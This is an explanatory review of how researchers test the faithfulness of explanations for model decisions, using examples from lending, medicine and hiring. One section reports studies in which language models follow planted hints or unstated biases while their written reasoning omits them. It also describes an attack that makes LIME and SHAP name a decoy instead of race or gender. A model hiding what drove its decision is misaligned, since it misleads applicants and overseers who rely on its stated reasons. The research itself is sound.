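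Such conflicts can arise even in an ordinary model. Shanklin and colleagues built one with four features in which adding a feature never lowers the score, and wrote three explanations of the same output. Each explanation ranked first on a different one of the three measures. A bank could therefore justify any of the three explanations by choosing the measure that ranks it first.

Deletion tests can also miss a feature that matters. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that needs only one of two features. If the bank approves anyone who has either a guarantor or collateral, an applicant with both will still be approved when the bank deletes the guarantor. A test that deletes the guarantor first will rate it as useless, although a guarantor alone would have been enough to get the loan.

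Deleting features may also produce a file unlike any in the model's training data. The bank has to replace the income with some value, such as zero or the average, which may be implausible given the applicant's other details. The score may then fall because the input is unusual, whether or not income was important.

### Removing features and retraining the model

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to solve this problem with a method called remove and retrain (ROAR). The explanation method being tested ranks the pixels of every image by importance. ROAR replaces the top-ranked pixels, for example the top 10%, with the average colour, then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the explanation method picked the pixels that carry the most information, the new network should be much less accurate.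 Hooker and colleagues applied ROAR to three large image collections, produced 540 altered datasets, and trained five networks on each.

The experiment showed how misleading deletion without retraining can be. A network's accuracy on ImageNet pictures fell from 76.68% to 0.5% when Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture. A new network trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still there, and the original network had failed mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures.

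Plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels or an edge detector. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which both add noise to an image several times and combine the resulting maps, did far better than chance. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation performed about equally badly, although plain gradients had passed the scrambling test and Guided Backpropagation had failed it.

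ROAR has its own weakness, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, because the retrained network is not the one that the explanation describes. Zhou and colleagues show that the test can therefore count against a correct explanation. Suppose the bank's model uses income and ignores the amount of tax the applicant paid, although tax would predict repayment equally well. An explanation correctly marks income as important. When the bank deletes income and retrains, the new model uses tax instead, and accuracy stays the same, as if income had not mattered. Hooker and colleagues suggest deleting more features until accuracy drops sharply, which can reveal that several features carried the same information, but not which of them the original model used.

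The deletions can also reveal the answer. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a network that must decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation marks the object, and the tester blanks it out. The retrained network can still answer correctly from the position of the blank patch, so the good explanation scores badly. They found that this leak was significant for popular methods on real images. They also noted that the ranking of methods could depend on whether the tester removed the most or the least important pixels first.

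Their alternative fills the gaps with values that blend into the surrounding picture and skips the retraining. It gave more consistent rankings and used up to 99% less computation. But *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that results still depended on processing unrelated to the model, such as blurring the attribution map beforehand. Such processing could therefore raise a method's score without making its explanations more faithful.

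A good result in ROAR is evidence that the marked features contain information about the correct answer. That might help a bank decide which data to stop collecting, but it is weak evidence about how the bank's current model processed one person's application.

### Planting a known cause

Haufe and colleagues recommend testing explanation methods on data for which the correct explanation is known. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) describes an early test of this kind, in which researchers trained a network on pictures of dogs and birds whose backgrounds predicted the label. The attribution methods highlighted the backgrounds. Zhou and colleagues objected that the researchers had assumed, without proof, that the network relied on the backgrounds. A network they trained on the same data could reach high accuracy from the animals alone.

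Their own design removes this doubt. They took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned the labels at random, so that nothing about the birds could predict the label. Then they altered every picture that had one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region. Any network that predicted the labels well had to be using the alteration. They trained 100 networks and tested LIME, SHAP and three other methods on the roughly 70 that were more than 95% accurate.

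A correct explanation would give nearly all the credit to the altered region, but none of the methods did so consistently. SHAP did best, giving an average of 69% of the credit to altered regions that covered an average of 40% of the picture. A random map would have given them about 40%, so SHAP did better than chance, but it still gave almost a third of the credit to parts of the picture that could not help the network.

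In a later paper, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the harder situation in which the person looking at the explanation doesn't know what to look for. They trained networks on hand and knee X-rays and on pictures of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the images of one category. They counted a network as relying on the planted signal only if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into that category. For comparison, they used normal networks for which the figure was below 10%.

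Attribution methods could reveal the tag or the stripes if the tester already suspected them and chose images containing them, but the methods were less effective at revealing the blur. When the tester had only ordinary images, the maps from a faulty network looked too much like those from a normal one to reveal the fault conclusively. The methods also raised false alarms by highlighting the planted signal in networks that didn't rely on it.

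Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a network for use. None of the explanation methods helped participants who had not been told about possible false signals. Among those who had been told, only one method showed evidence of a benefit, and only when the signal was visible. That method tests for a concept that the user names in advance. These results limit what the famous successes prove, because developers who found that a model relied on text printed on X-rays could plainly see the text in the images. A supervisor who doesn't know which shortcut a loan model has learned is in a worse position to detect it.

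Of these four kinds of test, those with planted causes provide the clearest evidence, because testers know the right explanation and can recognize a wrong one. But the model's output in such a test has an unusually simple cause. A method that finds a single watermark may still misjudge how much each factor contributed when income, debt and a guarantor affect the score together.

### Three choices in every measure

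Shanklin and colleagues offer a reason why the measures disagree. Every measure that compares an explanation with a model's scores requires researchers to choose which altered inputs to try, which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results into one number. Researchers seldom defend these choices.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness differ in the first two choices. For sufficiency, the bank keeps only the income and checks whether the score stays high. For comprehensiveness, it removes only the income and checks whether the score falls. The third choice can matter as much. Faithfulness correlation, for example, measures whether the score falls furthest when the tester removes the features with the largest total attribution. Doubling every attribution leaves that correlation unchanged but could make infidelity much worse, because the predicted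 changes would be twice as large. A bank that wants only to rank reasons could accept the doubled numbers, but an applicant who read them as points on the score would be misled.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published measures in this form without changing how any of them ranked explanations. They conclude that researchers broadly agree that a faithful explanation makes an accurate claim about the model's behaviour, but that calling an explanation faithful doesn't specify what the claim is. "Income was the main reason" can mean that income was enough for approval or that approval depended on it. The two results for income and the signature answer different questions, so a better instrument would not make them agree, whereas if two laboratories get different alcohol readings from the same breath sample, at least one has made an error.

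The argument covers feature attributions and lists of selected features. It doesn't cover ROAR, which changes the model as well as the input. Shanklin and colleagues suggest only that a similar analysis might work for counterfactuals. The argument also uses the model's behaviour as the standard of accuracy. Someone who wanted to know what happened inside the network could reject that standard, since two networks can produce the same scores by different calculations. The standard is adequate for most loan disputes, because the applicant wants to know what the bank's model would have done with different information.

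### How one bank selects its reasons for refusal

Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure from consumer lending to find out whether a real setting can settle these choices. Researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed the procedure in 2022, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. It selects the principal reasons that American lenders must give in adverse action notices. The official commentary says these reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin and colleagues report that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its 2022 and 2023 circulars in 2025. The footnote about validating post-hoc methods is therefore no longer in force even as guidance, but lenders must still state accurate reasons.

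The procedure groups related features into factors that an applicant would understand, such as credit history. It then applies a version of SHAP to these factors, starting from a reference profile that the model would approve rather than from the average score. The factors with the largest values become the stated reasons.

Shanklin and colleagues identified the measure of faithfulness that the procedure implicitly uses. By that measure, no notice of the same length scores higher than the one the procedure selects. A bank that validated the procedure with this measure would therefore always get a perfect result, so the measure itself needs justification.

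The reference profile should, with good reason, be close to the cut-off. A notice explains why the bank refused an applicant instead of approving them, so the natural comparison is with someone who only just qualified. One of the methods in the official commentary makes a similar comparison, which helps applicants see where they fell short. The Wells Fargo researchers allow for such a profile, but their illustration uses a favourable one, at the 75th percentile of each feature. Suppose people who barely qualify have typically been in their jobs for five years, the applicant for six, and the favourable profile for fifteen. Length of employment could then appear among the reasons for refusal even though the applicant does better on it than people the bank accepts.

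The setting doesn't determine how to treat factors that work together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, an applicant has a short credit history, uses a large share of their available credit, has missed payments, and has recently applied for credit several times. The model's output is the log-odds of default, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of default. The short history and high credit use add 4 to the log-odds only when they occur together.

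| Factor | Value under the bank's procedure | Fall in log-odds if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of available credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit applications | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list the missed payments and the recent applications, but correcting either of the other two factors would reduce the risk score more. If the figure for credit use were wrong, correcting it would help the applicant most, but they would have no reason to check it.

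Ranking factors by the right-hand column instead would fail in other cases. Suppose the model adds a penalty if an applicant has either missed payments or a recent bankruptcy. For someone with both, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor would get any credit for it. The procedure at least divides a joint effect without counting it twice. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender using it must explain why dividing the effect should decide which reasons an applicant sees, and how the result helps people find errors. They leave the other two choices in the measure to future work: what counts as a good response and how to combine the results.

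The case partly supports the idea that an explanation's use can determine how to measure its faithfulness. The law and its purpose favour one kind of reference profile, but the purpose of correcting errors conflicts with dividing responsibility for a decision neatly among the inputs. A regulator could resolve the conflict by deciding which purpose comes first. Until one does, two lenders with identical models could give the same applicant different reasons, and each could call its notice faithful.

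### When explanation methods disagree

Lenders may also get different reasons because they use different explanation methods. Krishna and colleagues called this the disagreement problem in a 2022 paper, and researchers have since used the paper's measures to compare explanations. The simplest measure is the proportion of the most important features that two explanations share. Stricter versions also require the features to have the same rank, or the same sign, which shows whether a feature raised or lowered the score.

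In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) used four methods to explain a neural network's prediction that a patient had diabetes. Plain gradients gave most weight to a measure of family history, while SHAP gave most weight to blood glucose. SHAP also indicated that the patient's body mass index counted against the diagnosis, whereas LIME and integrated gradients indicated that it counted in favour. A doctor who used only one of these methods would not know that they disagreed.

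Comparing explanation methods with each other doesn't by itself prove any of them right or wrong. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while SHAP averages over much larger ones, so a feature can have different signs in the two without either being wrong. LIME and SHAP can agree and both be wrong in the same way, because both run the model on artificial inputs, and the model may behave differently on those than on real ones.

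A known attack exploits the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate to explain a model. The attacker builds a model that decides real cases by race or gender but switches to a harmless decoy feature when an input looks like one of these artificial ones. The explanation then lists the decoy, rather than race or gender, as the most important feature. Rawal and colleagues used this attack to test AXE, their measure of explanation quality.

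AXE uses only real cases. Suppose an explanation ranks debt as the most important feature in an applicant's refusal. AXE finds the past applicants with the most similar debts, ignoring everything else about them, and checks what the model decided for them. If the model refused most of them, debt alone predicts this applicant's refusal, and the explanation passes. The AXE score is the share of cases in which such a prediction matches the model's output. The user must choose how many important features to use and how many similar cases to consult.

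Rawal and colleagues ran ten comparisons using data on German loans, defendants scored by COMPAS, and crime in American communities. Each comparison tested whether a measure scored explanations that named the protected feature higher than those that named a decoy. The measure AXE did so all ten times. A measure that changes the important features and records how much the output moves failed three times, and one that changes the unimportant features failed seven times. For the German loan model that the researchers built to deceive LIME, AXE scored the true explanation 1.00 and the decoy 0.68, while the measure that changes important features scored them 0.032 and 0.148.

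These results make a strong case against relying on deletion tests when somebody may have built the model to produce misleading results on them. They don't show that AXE is a general test of what a model uses, because AXE rewards features that predict the output whether or not the model uses them. If a bank's model uses only postcodes, and almost everyone in each postcode belongs to the same ethnic group, an explanation that wrongly named ethnicity could score very well. The ten comparisons didn't test this, because the decoys predicted the models' outputs correctly in at most 77% of cases, so none was a close substitute for race or gender. Each model also had one dominant feature, while the refused borrower's score may depend on several.

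Rawal and colleagues argue that an explanation should not depend on how a model treats unrealistic inputs. This makes sense for an investigator who wants to know how a bank treated its actual customers. It suits recourse less well, because an applicant who plans to save more or change jobs may end up with a combination of traits that no past customer had. The bank then has to run the model on that combination, which is the kind of test AXE was designed to avoid.

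### Whether faithfulness can be measured at all

Some researchers have concluded that faithfulness is not a usable standard. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study that found some measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Another from the same year questioned whether faithfulness was "a sensible design goal" for graph neural networks, which process data about connections. Afroogh and colleagues similarly argue that nobody can know how faithful an explanation of a true black box is. The test results give this view some support. Guided Backpropagation failed when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the network, passed when Yona and Greenfeld changed the pictures, did no better than chance in ROAR, and beat plain gradients when Binder and colleagues covered parts of the image.

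The opposing view is that these tests measured different things and that the intended use should decide which one counts. Yona and Greenfeld similarly proposed in 2021 asking which method is better for a given task instead of trying to rule methods out altogether. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) gives two examples of such tasks. The first is to determine whether raising a feature slightly would increase the model's output. To find the right answer, the researchers altered the feature many times within a fixed range and compared the average output after increases with the average after decreases, then checked whether the attribution gave the same answer. The second is to determine whether altering the feature moves the output more than altering 80% of the other features would, which needs a different calculation and may favour a different method.

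A bank could test SHAP in this way before telling applicants that a higher income would help them. It would have to specify the size of the increase, because a method that is accurate for an extra £500 may be inaccurate for an extra £15,000. The test would give an error rate for one claim about one model. Disputes over sufficiency and comprehensiveness would not affect that error rate, because the claim doesn't involve either measure.

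The view that the right measure depends on how an explanation is used is more convincing, at least for claims as definite as this one. Anyone with access to a model can observe how it responds to a stated change, and researchers can agree on that response even if they disagree about what faithfulness means. The sceptics are right about vaguer claims, such as which of two interacting factors was the "main" reason. The Wells Fargo case shows that even a detailed legal setting can leave part of the meaning unsettled.

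Even if the measure is tied to the use, a bank can still pick a test it is sure to pass. Rawal and colleagues note that a tester can define the changes in a deletion test so that the test reproduces LIME or SHAP exactly and gives that method a perfect score. Shanklin and colleagues therefore want organisations to report the three choices behind their measure and the reasons for them. A regulator could then object, before the bank sent its first notice, that a reference profile was too favourable or that the test didn't cover joint effects.

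## Whether a language model's stated reasons can be relied on

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now read loan files, answer medical questions and screen job applicants. *PopResume* (2026) describes their use in hiring as expanding rapidly. A language model can write its own explanation in prose that an applicant understands without help. LIME and SHAP calculate their numbers from a model's scores, but nothing comparable ties a written reason to the decision it accompanies.

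A language model produces text one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it. Reasoning written before the answer, called a chain of thought, can therefore influence the answer, while a justification written afterwards cannot. Developers train "reasoning models" to write a long chain of thought, often called the thinking, and then a shorter visible answer. This reasoning may still not influence the answer, because the model might have given the same answer without it.

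Suppose a bank's language model refuses a loan and writes that the applicant's debt is too high for their income. A clerk can check both figures against the form. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems, similarly checks whether a model's assessments match the résumé, but notes that a match doesn't show how the model reached its decision. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes the same point about medicine. Reasons can be complete and correct without having caused the answer, so a tester has to change something and see whether the answer changes.

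### How researchers test a stated reason

One way to test a model's stated reasons is to add a cue that should be irrelevant to the decision. For example, the bank could write on the file that the branch manager expects a refusal. If the model then refuses an application it would otherwise have approved, and its stated reasons mention only debt, those reasons omit the cue that changed the decision.

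Another test alters the reasoning itself, by cutting it short or inserting a mistake, and has the model answer again from the altered text. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning probably had little effect on it. The reasoning could still accurately describe how the model reached its answer, but there is less reason to believe that it does.

Testers can also change a fact in the case, such as the applicant's income or name, and compare the effect on the decision with the model's stated reasons. Like the deletion tests for feature attributions, this test can miss a fact that matters.

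### What the tests with hints found

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a chain of thought could leave out a cue that had influenced the answer. Before a question, they placed worked examples that were biased towards certain answers. The model's answers followed the bias, but its chain of thought gave other reasons.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested a model with 175 billion parameters by altering its reasoning on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The reasoning also helped more on algebra, where accuracy rose from 28% to 43%. On the easiest science questions, accuracy was 96% with or without it.

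Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. This did not improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning didn't come merely from having more text to process. Rewording the reasoning made little difference either, which suggests that its benefit did not depend on the exact wording. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the largest model did. The researchers concluded that people who need faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model. But these tests measure whether the reasoning affected the answer, and Lanham and colleagues had no independent record of the model's real process to compare the reasoning with.

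In 2025, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, tested two reasoning models. Its researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and examined the cases where the model used the hint. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought in 25% of these cases and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average, so the length and detail of an explanation did not show that it was complete.

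The same researchers trained models on questions where following a wrong hint earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but in most set-ups they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Training can therefore teach a model to rely on a factor without teaching it to state that factor. A bank that trains a language model to reproduce its past lending decisions should not expect the model's stated reasons to reveal every factor it learns to rely on.

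Rates from such tests depend heavily on how researchers run them. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned cues more often than ordinary models did, and that rates varied widely by type of cue. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek R1, almost twice Anthropic's figure, and says the gap may be due to differences in hint wording, model version and the criteria for counting a mention. A bank therefore could not defend itself by quoting either figure as a fixed property of the model.

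Which part of the text people see also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced an openly available reasoning model.

| | Hint appears in the visible answer | Hint missing from the visible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hint appears in the thinking | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Hint missing from the thinking | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The thinking mentioned the hint in almost 88% of cases, but the visible answer in only 33%. An applicant who received only the answer would usually not have learned about the hint. However, the study searched for keywords, which can appear without any statement that the hint affected the decision, so the 88% may overstate how much a reader would learn from the thinking.

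*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested the explanations that models give after they answer. The researchers inserted a sentence into the model's thinking that gave a reason for leaving an expected name, such as Einstein's, out of a list. The inserted reasons affected the lists, but the models did not disclose this when asked. A language model's explanation of its decision is also generated text, so it needs testing too.

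### Tests on medical questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 questions from a medical exam collection. Each model had to give up to five reasoning steps and quote the part of the question that each step relied on. The researchers then blanked out the text quoted for one step at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

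This result is weaker evidence against the explanations than it seems. One question describes a baby with repeated infections, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, and a model may recognise the disease from any two of these signs. Each sign can therefore be a genuine reason even if removing it alone does not change the model's answer. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time misses such combinations.

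They also found that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong, and took this as a likely sign of unfaithful reasoning. But ChatGPT's correction rate is based on only the eight questions it had answered wrongly. Across all 100 questions, the removals slightly lowered every model's accuracy.

The test with hints gave clearer results. When Afolabi and colleagues added a line naming a wrong option as correct, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51% of these cases, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. The models may have followed the hint partly because developers train them to follow what users write, but their explanations should still have mentioned it. If a referral letter contains a mistaken diagnosis, a doctor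 needs to know whether the model reached the same diagnosis from the symptoms or copied it from the letter.

The models hardly favoured option B after the researchers gave them a subtler cue, three worked examples in which the right answer was always B. Older models had been susceptible to such patterns, so a hospital can't assume that test results for last year's model apply to this year's.

A hospital also cannot use a model's accuracy as a substitute for testing its stated reasons. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested several models on 150 medical exam questions and found that the concepts cited for correct answers often had less causal influence than those cited for wrong ones. This may be because a model depends least on its stated reasons when a question is easiest for it, as Lanham and colleagues had seen with school science.

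### Tests on loans and job applications

In tests that use exam questions, researchers choose the cue that might influence the model. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, instead looked for influences that nobody had planted, in decisions about job interviews, loans and university places. For each task, a language model read a sample of 30 applications and proposed attributes that might affect the decision, such as religion or writing style. It then wrote two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one without, and the model being tested made a decision on each version.

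If an attribute has no influence, the few decisions that differ between the two versions should favour it about as often as they go against it. The size of the effect is (b − c)/n, where b is the number of applications that succeed only with the attribute, c is the number that succeed only without it, and n is the total. A statistical test shows whether the imbalance could be due to chance. Arcuschin and colleagues used another language model to check whether the stated reasons cited the attribute in the cases where the decision changed. They called an attribute an "unverbalized bias" if it had a significant effect but was cited in no more than 30% of those cases.

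Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier Claude model, approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when an added sentence identified the applicant as belonging to a minority religion, a net difference of about 90 approvals over 2,500 applications. Religion appeared in the stated reasons for 12.4% of the changed decisions. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the debt-to-income ratio was too serious to overcome in the explanation for the refusal, but was outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the explanation for the approval. A loan officer who read only one of these explanations would have found nothing wrong with it.

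Two of Google's Gemma models approved formally written applications 3.3 and 4.4 points more often, and they too usually did not cite the style. Across all three tasks, every unstated effect of gender favoured women and every unstated effect of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) found effects in similar directions in most of the 18 models it tested, which rated applicants for credit, jobs and housing. It measured the ratings rather than the stated reasons, but its results make it less likely that the effects are peculiar to one set of applications.

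Arcuschin and colleagues checked their method by instructing a model to favour or penalise an attribute, either openly or without saying so in its reasoning. The method detected 34 of the 40 secret biases and never classed an open bias as secret. This is the kind of validation that Haufe and colleagues recommend for feature attributions, and it makes the main results more credible. But a rewritten application may differ in more than the intended attribute, and the method can't find an influence that nobody proposes.

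The method also defines a stated reason broadly. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, often mentioned applicants' backgrounds, sometimes only to call them "irrelevant to financial underwriting". The method counts such a remark as stating the factor, even if the factor changed the decision. An applicant who read it would then believe the opposite of the truth, so the method may miss some of the most misleading explanations.

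Some researchers compare a model's stated reasons with SHAP values instead. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) treats a language model's explanations as unverified claims and regards disagreement with SHAP as a warning against using the model. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) makes a similar comparison for loan repayment and bankruptcy. Disagreement is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether the stated reasons or the SHAP values are wrong. If the model gives the applicant's debt as its reason, the bank can learn more by lowering the debt in the file and running the model again, several times if its answers vary.

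### When the model needs its written reasoning

Most of these experiments use questions that a model can answer without writing much. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that their tasks were not hard enough to require a chain of thought, and suggested that on harder tasks a model might be unable to avoid stating its real reasoning. If so, a model's written reasoning is useful evidence of how it reached its answer when it can't do the task without writing that reasoning out.

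*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) supports this argument. Its hints did not name an answer but contained a puzzle, such as a calculation, that the model had to solve before it could follow the hint. The study repeated an earlier experiment and extended it to eleven models and four more families of hint. When models needed to write out the puzzle to solve it, their reasoning usually showed that they had followed the hint. They also tended to write it out when they could have solved it silently. The researchers suspect that this habit comes from later stages of training. Nobody had instructed the models to conceal anything, so the result may not hold for a model with an incentive to do so.

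Arcuschin and colleagues object that reasoning can be necessary for an answer without containing everything that influenced it. To assess a loan application, for example, a model may have to add up three years of bank statements, and it may be unable to do so without writing down the sums. A clerk can check those sums, and they are good evidence of how the model arrived at a debt ratio of 38%. But deciding whether 38% is too high needs no written calculation, and identical ratios led to opposite decisions at this step. Training a model to reason at length doesn't seem to remove the problem. The reasoning model QwQ-32B had as many unstated influences on its loan decisions as a comparable model without that training.

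The case for written reasoning is therefore convincing for calculations and chains of deduction, but not for the judgements that applicants are most likely to dispute. A bank should keep the full reasoning, because a mention of religion in it would be a good reason to investigate. It should not treat the lack of one as evidence that religion played no part.

### VERDICT and decisions by a solver

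Another approach is to stop the language model from making the decision. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), by researchers at Stanford and three other institutions, presents VERDICT, a system that decides whether a patient meets the entry criteria of a clinical trial. Leonelli's Glassbox Framework divides the work similarly, but it is a proposal, whereas VERDICT has been tested.

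A language model first translates the trial's eligibility criteria into a logical formula. A trial for adults with stage IV cancer who are not pregnant becomes (age ≥ 18) ∧ (stage = IV) ∧ ¬pregnant, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The model then searches the patient's record for each item and labels it as observed, filled in by a stated policy, or unresolved. A solver, a program that checks whether logical conditions can all be true at once, decides whether the patient is eligible. If the record gives stage III, this conflicts with the stage IV condition and the patient is ineligible.

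A related program finds the smallest set of changes that would reverse the decision, here a change from stage III to stage IV. For unresolved items, the solver looks for values that would make the patient eligible, and VERDICT lists those values as assumptions. Finally, a language model puts the result into prose without deciding anything.

VERDICT was also slightly more accurate than the alternatives. On 363 patient-trial pairs, with GPT-5-mini as the language model, it scored 0.828 on F1, a measure that penalises both wrong acceptances and missed eligible patients. The best system in which a language model made the decision scored 0.776. Such systems also followed the policy on missing information inconsistently. Their final decisions agreed with it only 71% to 81% of the time, even though it had already been applied to each criterion.

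The researchers tested the stated reasons on patients whom a system had rejected. They had a language model edit each patient's record to remove the stated obstacles, then ran the system again. If the reasons were sufficient, the decision should change. A second language model discarded unsuitable edits, and a clinician reviewed a sample of the rest. The final column adjusts the results for edits the clinician considered invalid.

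| System | Edits that passed the automatic check | Decisions that changed | Adjusted estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERDICT | 67% | 84.3% | 80.9% (56–95%) |
| Language model that assesses each criterion in turn (GPT-4.1) | 84% | 65.0% | 72.7% (65–82%) |
| Language model that gives one overall verdict | 95% | 48.9% | 51.4% (40–68%) |
| ZSPM, an earlier language-model system | 84% | 26.6% | 24.1% (17–30%) |

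The low rates for the last two systems mean that patients could often remove every obstacle they were told about and still be rejected. VERDICT's lead over the best language model is less certain, because the clinician reviewed only 15 of its edited records and found seven valid, and the two adjusted intervals overlap. Within the formula, VERDICT's stated changes always reverse the decision, because the solver derives both from the same conditions. The failures arise when a language model edits the record or rereads it.

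VERDICT disagreed with the reference answer in 59 of 363 cases, and the researchers traced each disagreement to its cause. In 31, the system had filled in missing information differently from the people who wrote the reference answers, and in 14 the reference used a looser standard than strict eligibility. Ten came from mistakes in translating the text, three involved criteria that can't be settled from a patient's record, and one came from an incomplete trial description. Each condition links back to its source, so a reviewer can locate such errors much more easily than in a paragraph of prose.

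A valid derivation can still rest on very little confirmed information. In one example, VERDICT classified a 65-year-old man with a suspected blood clot in the lung as eligible, although his age was the only main entry requirement his record confirmed. The explanation listed 12 items to confirm at a visit, including whether he had the clot, but someone who read only the word "eligible" would have been misled.

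VERDICT also requires written criteria to translate. A bank with a rule capping repayments at 40% of income could use the same design, and a refused applicant could dispute the income figure, the translation or the rule. If the bank's model instead learned its thresholds from past repayments, a solver would have no such rule to apply.

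## What outsiders can learn and check from the explanations they are given

Most of the tests described so far require running the model. A refused applicant usually can't do that, and neither can a consumer group that collects complaints about a bank. They see only the decisions and the explanations that came with them. What they can conclude depends on how much they already know about the model and whether the bank has told them the truth.

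### What an explanation adds to the decision

Günther and colleagues conjectured that every applicant can get a useful local explanation only if the model is already simple. In their 2025 paper they proved a first version of this by comparing what an outsider knows before and after receiving an explanation. The outsider begins with a set F of functions the bank might be using, such as all decision trees with up to three levels of questions. When the bank reports the score for an application x₀, the outsider can discard every function that gives x₀ a different score. The explanation then lets them discard any remaining function that would have produced a different explanation. If f is the bank's function and E is the explanation method, the functions that remain are:

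- after the decision, every g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)
- after the explanation, every g that also has E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀)

Both sets usually contain infinitely many functions, so counting them doesn't help. Günther and colleagues instead compare the sets' Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels. Each of n randomly drawn applications is labelled +1 or −1 by a coin toss. A function's fit is the average of its score times the label across the n applications. The complexity is the best fit any function in the set can reach, averaged over many repetitions of the draw and the coin tosses. The formula is E[sup (1/n) Σ σᵢg(xᵢ)], where σᵢ is the label of application xᵢ and "sup" means the highest value any g in the set can reach.

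Suppose a set contains only two functions, one that gives every applicant 1 and one that gives every applicant −1. With two applications, the coins agree half the time, and one of the functions then fits them perfectly, scoring 1. When the coins differ, both functions score 0, so the complexity is ½. If an explanation ruled out one function, the complexity would fall to zero, because a single function fits random labels no better than chance.

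An explanation is informative if the set of functions still possible after it has lower complexity than the set left by the decision alone. Ruling out a few functions is not enough. For example, a decision tree's score is constant within each leaf, so its gradient is zero for almost every applicant. Learning that the gradient is zero rules out only the trees that split exactly at the applicant's own figures, and the remaining trees can fit random noise as well as before. By this definition, an explanation can also be faithful to the model but uninformative, as when a bank "explains" a score by repeating it.

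### Why the slope at one point can mislead

Imagine a graph with income along the bottom and the approval score up the side. The bank's model is a straight line that passes through 0.30 at £30,000 and reaches the cut-off of 0.45 at £45,000. Now add tiny ripples to the line, each about £63 wide and at most 0.001 high. From a distance the curve looks like the same line, but the sides of the ripples are steep. The slope at £30,000 therefore depends on which part of a ripple happens to be there. With income x in thousands of pounds, three such models are:

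| Model | Score at £30,000 | Slope there, per extra £1,000 | Score at £45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x/100 | 0.30 | +0.01 | 0.450 |
| x/100 + 0.001 sin(100(x − 30)) | 0.30 | +0.11 | 0.449 |
| x/100 − 0.001 sin(100(x − 30)) | 0.30 | −0.09 | 0.451 |

An applicant who relied on the slope of +0.11 would expect an extra £1,364 to get them the loan, when they need about £15,000. Someone who received the slope of −0.09 would conclude that a pay rise would hurt their chances. LIME would probably avoid both mistakes here if it sampled incomes thousands of pounds apart, because the ripples would average out. But an outsider can't tell whether the sampling was wide enough without knowing how wide the ripples are.

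If an outsider knows only that the function has a slope everywhere, the slope at one point is never informative. To prove this, Günther and colleagues take a function that fits the coin labels as well as possible and bend it in a tiny area around x₀ until its slope at x₀ matches the explanation. The randomly drawn applications almost certainly lie outside that area, so the function still fits their labels just as well. Limiting how steep the function can be does not prevent this. The slope becomes informative only if there is also a limit on how quickly it can change, because then the slope at £30,000 restricts what the score can be at £31,000.

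### Which explanations are informative for which models

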